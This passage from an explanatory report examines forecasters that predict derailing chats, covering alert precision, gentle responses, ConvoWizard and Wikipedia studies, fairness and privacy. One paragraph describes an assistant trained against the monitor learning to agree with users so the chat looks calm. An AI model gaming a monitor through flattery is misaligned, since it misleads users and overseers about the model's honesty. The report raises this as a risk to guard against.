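The recall and false positive rates are just as uncertain. Both could get worse on chats, as they often did when Yuan and colleagues applied forecasters to a different site. But the false positive rate might instead fall sharply. Every civil thread in the Reddit collection is an argument under the same post as one that derailed, so the two are hard to tell apart. A chat in which someone asks for a soup recipe should be much easier to recognise as harmless.

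For half of the alerts to be right at a base rate of 1%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.7% with the waiting rule's recall, or 0.9% with Recast's. Raising Recast's threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would only increase the share of correct alerts from about 5% to 8%.

A second check could help more. If a slower, more careful model reviewed every Recast alert and kept 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones, about 79 correct alerts and 61 false ones would remain, so 57% would be right. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the second model is just as accurate on chats the first wrongly flagged, and both may well flag a chat that is sarcastic but friendly.

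A developer can measure the real rates by running the monitor before its alerts trigger any action. People would check the alerts and a random sample of the chats it let pass. Estimating a false positive rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points would take roughly 9,500 civil chats. The sample has to come from ordinary use, since a collection of difficult cases would give the wrong rates.

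### Responses that suit a weak alert

At a precision of 2.5%, there are 39 false alarms for every correct alert. To avoid net harm, the response must do at least 39 times as much good after a correct alert as it does harm after each false alarm. With Recast's figures, the ratio is about 14. These ratios favour gentle responses, and the table suggests how much precision each kind of response would need. The last column is a judgment, not a research finding.

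| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Silent change of approach | A slightly more careful reply than necessary | A few percent |
| Different model | A slower or costlier reply, or a noticeable change of manner | A few percent to 20% |
| Warning to the user | Irritation, and less attention to later warnings | About a third |
| Human review | A stranger reads a private chat | At least half |
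| Ending the chat | The user loses help or unfinished work | Only after actual abuse, not on a forecast |

The obvious first step is for the assistant to change its approach without announcing it. If the forecaster's estimate rises after a second wrong answer, the assistant could check its work again, admit what it can't do or ask which part is wrong, instead of apologising again. These responses are reasonable even when the user isn't angry. TrajSafe shows that advice of this kind can change an assistant's behaviour without many extra refusals, although it wasn't designed for quarrels.

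If a developer trains the assistant to lower the forecaster's estimate, the easiest way to do so may be to agree with whatever the user says. The monitor would then show a calmer chat while the assistant became less honest. Such training would need a separate check that the assistant still corrects false claims.

In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) tested a visible warning in real conversations between people. They built ConvoWizard, a browser extension for members of ChangeMyView. When someone clicked "reply", ConvoWizard used CRAFT to estimate whether the thread was tense. Every five seconds it then estimated whether the unfinished reply would increase or reduce the tension, and showed the result in red or green.

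In a survey of the 47 people who used the tool for a month, 54% said its warnings had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. But 62% said false alarms were common, while only 34% said missed tension was common. One wrote that the tool "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension". Another had stopped paying much attention to the feedback on drafts because it kept changing. Nearly half wanted better explanations, since the tool flagged replies as tense without explaining why.

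The researchers also ran a two-month experiment, which 14 people completed. The software randomly showed or hid its feedback for each post. In tense threads, people spent 189.5 seconds on a reply with the feedback and 174.2 without it, a 9% increase. Chang and colleagues attribute this increase to the warnings because the difference in calm threads, where no warning appeared at the start, was not significant. But the increase in calm threads was 7%, from 124.3 to 133.4 seconds, so much of the effect may come from having any feedback on the screen.

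In tense threads, the estimated risk of a draft also tended to fall while people wrote with the feedback on and to rise with it off, but the correlations were tiny (−0.06 and 0.05). People could see the score and reword their replies until the colour changed, so a lower score doesn't prove that the other person found the reply friendlier.

These volunteers wanted to avoid fights with other people. A user whose code has failed three times may not care about avoiding one with a program, and a message saying that the conversation is getting tense could easily make things worse. The more promising use of ConvoWizard's idea is on the assistant's side, where the software could score several drafts of a reply and show the user only the chosen one.

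The nearest evidence on human review comes from Wikipedia. In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine administrators and let them try a tool that ranked live discussions by CRAFT's estimate. An arrow showed whether the estimate had just risen or fallen. A ranked list suits a weak forecaster fairly well, because moderators can start at the top and stop when they run out of time.

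The administrators mostly agreed with the tool's estimates, but several disagreed about how a tense discussion would end. One expected an angry editor to "rage quit" instead of attacking anyone. A chat monitor would often see this outcome, since a frustrated user can easily close the window. Providers may also care about users leaving, but that needs a separate label from attacks.

Wikipedia's rules don't allow administrators to punish anyone because of a forecast. They can join the discussion, steer it back to the subject or remind people of the rules. Even this can backfire, because editors may take an administrator's arrival as a sign that punishment is coming. One administrator who spoke to Schluger and colleagues would trust a tool that highlighted a heated discussion, but not one that recommended blocking someone. Similarly, an assistant can reasonably end a chat after repeated abuse,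 but not just because a forecaster predicts it.

Checking the waiting rule's 2,711 alerts at two minutes each would also take about 90 hours, and would find 68 chats that were really going to derail. A much stricter threshold might make review feasible. *Toxicity Ahead* proposes automatic reminders for estimates between 0.3 and 0.7, and alerts to moderators only above 0.7. At 0.7, its best method caught only a third of the toxic threads, but it raised only one false alarm in 207 civil threads. If 1% of chats derailed, about 40% of alerts would be right at those rates, though a single false alarm is far too little evidence for a firm estimate.

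### Fair complaints and private conversations

False alarms are most likely to affect users who are angry for a good reason. On GitHub, failing code was the most common trigger, and people often bring failing code to assistants. Programming vocabulary can also cause false alarms, since programmers "kill" processes and "dump" memory without meaning any harm. Zeng and colleagues found that swearing is an unreliable sign too. Yuan and colleagues warn that a language model's labels may reflect biases about culture and dialect, and recommend human supervision.

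An average false positive rate can hide this problem. Suppose that 3% of civil chats contain an angry but fair complaint and the monitor wrongly flags 40% of those chats. If its overall false positive rate is 2%, they account for 60% of all false alarms. Developers should therefore test the monitor on a separate set of angry, legitimate chats and break the results down by subject and dialect. AERIC's evidence of support addresses a similar problem in the assistant's replies, but a monitor of users would need its own examples.

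An alert also doesn't identify who caused the trouble. The Wikipedia administrators wanted to know whether somebody had provoked an outburst, and they described editors who stay polite while wearing everyone else down. Schluger and colleagues advise against leaving that judgment to current forecasting programs. In a chat, the provocation may be the assistant's third confident wrong answer. Recording the result as a fact about the user would be unfair and would hide a fault that the developer could fix.

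Human review intrudes most on privacy, and people tell assistants things they would never post on a talk page. If a service with a million chats a day sent every alert from the waiting rule to a reviewer, staff would open about 271,000 private conversations daily, about 264,000 of them because of false alarms.

Automatic monitoring can also collect too much data. ConvoWizard stored the drafts it scored every five seconds, so its records could include sentences people deleted before posting. Its users had volunteered for a study, unlike users of an ordinary chat product. Five of the nine administrators wanted the ranking tool to show details about participants, such as usernames or past activity, and Schluger and colleagues point out that this raises moral concerns. A chat provider could build much fuller profiles, in which one bad evening would count against a user for months.

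A monitor that only adjusts the assistant's next reply can compute its estimate inside the system that already holds the conversation, pass advice to the assistant and delete the estimate when the chat ends. To check the monitor's accuracy, the developer could ask a small random sample of users for permission to review their chats.
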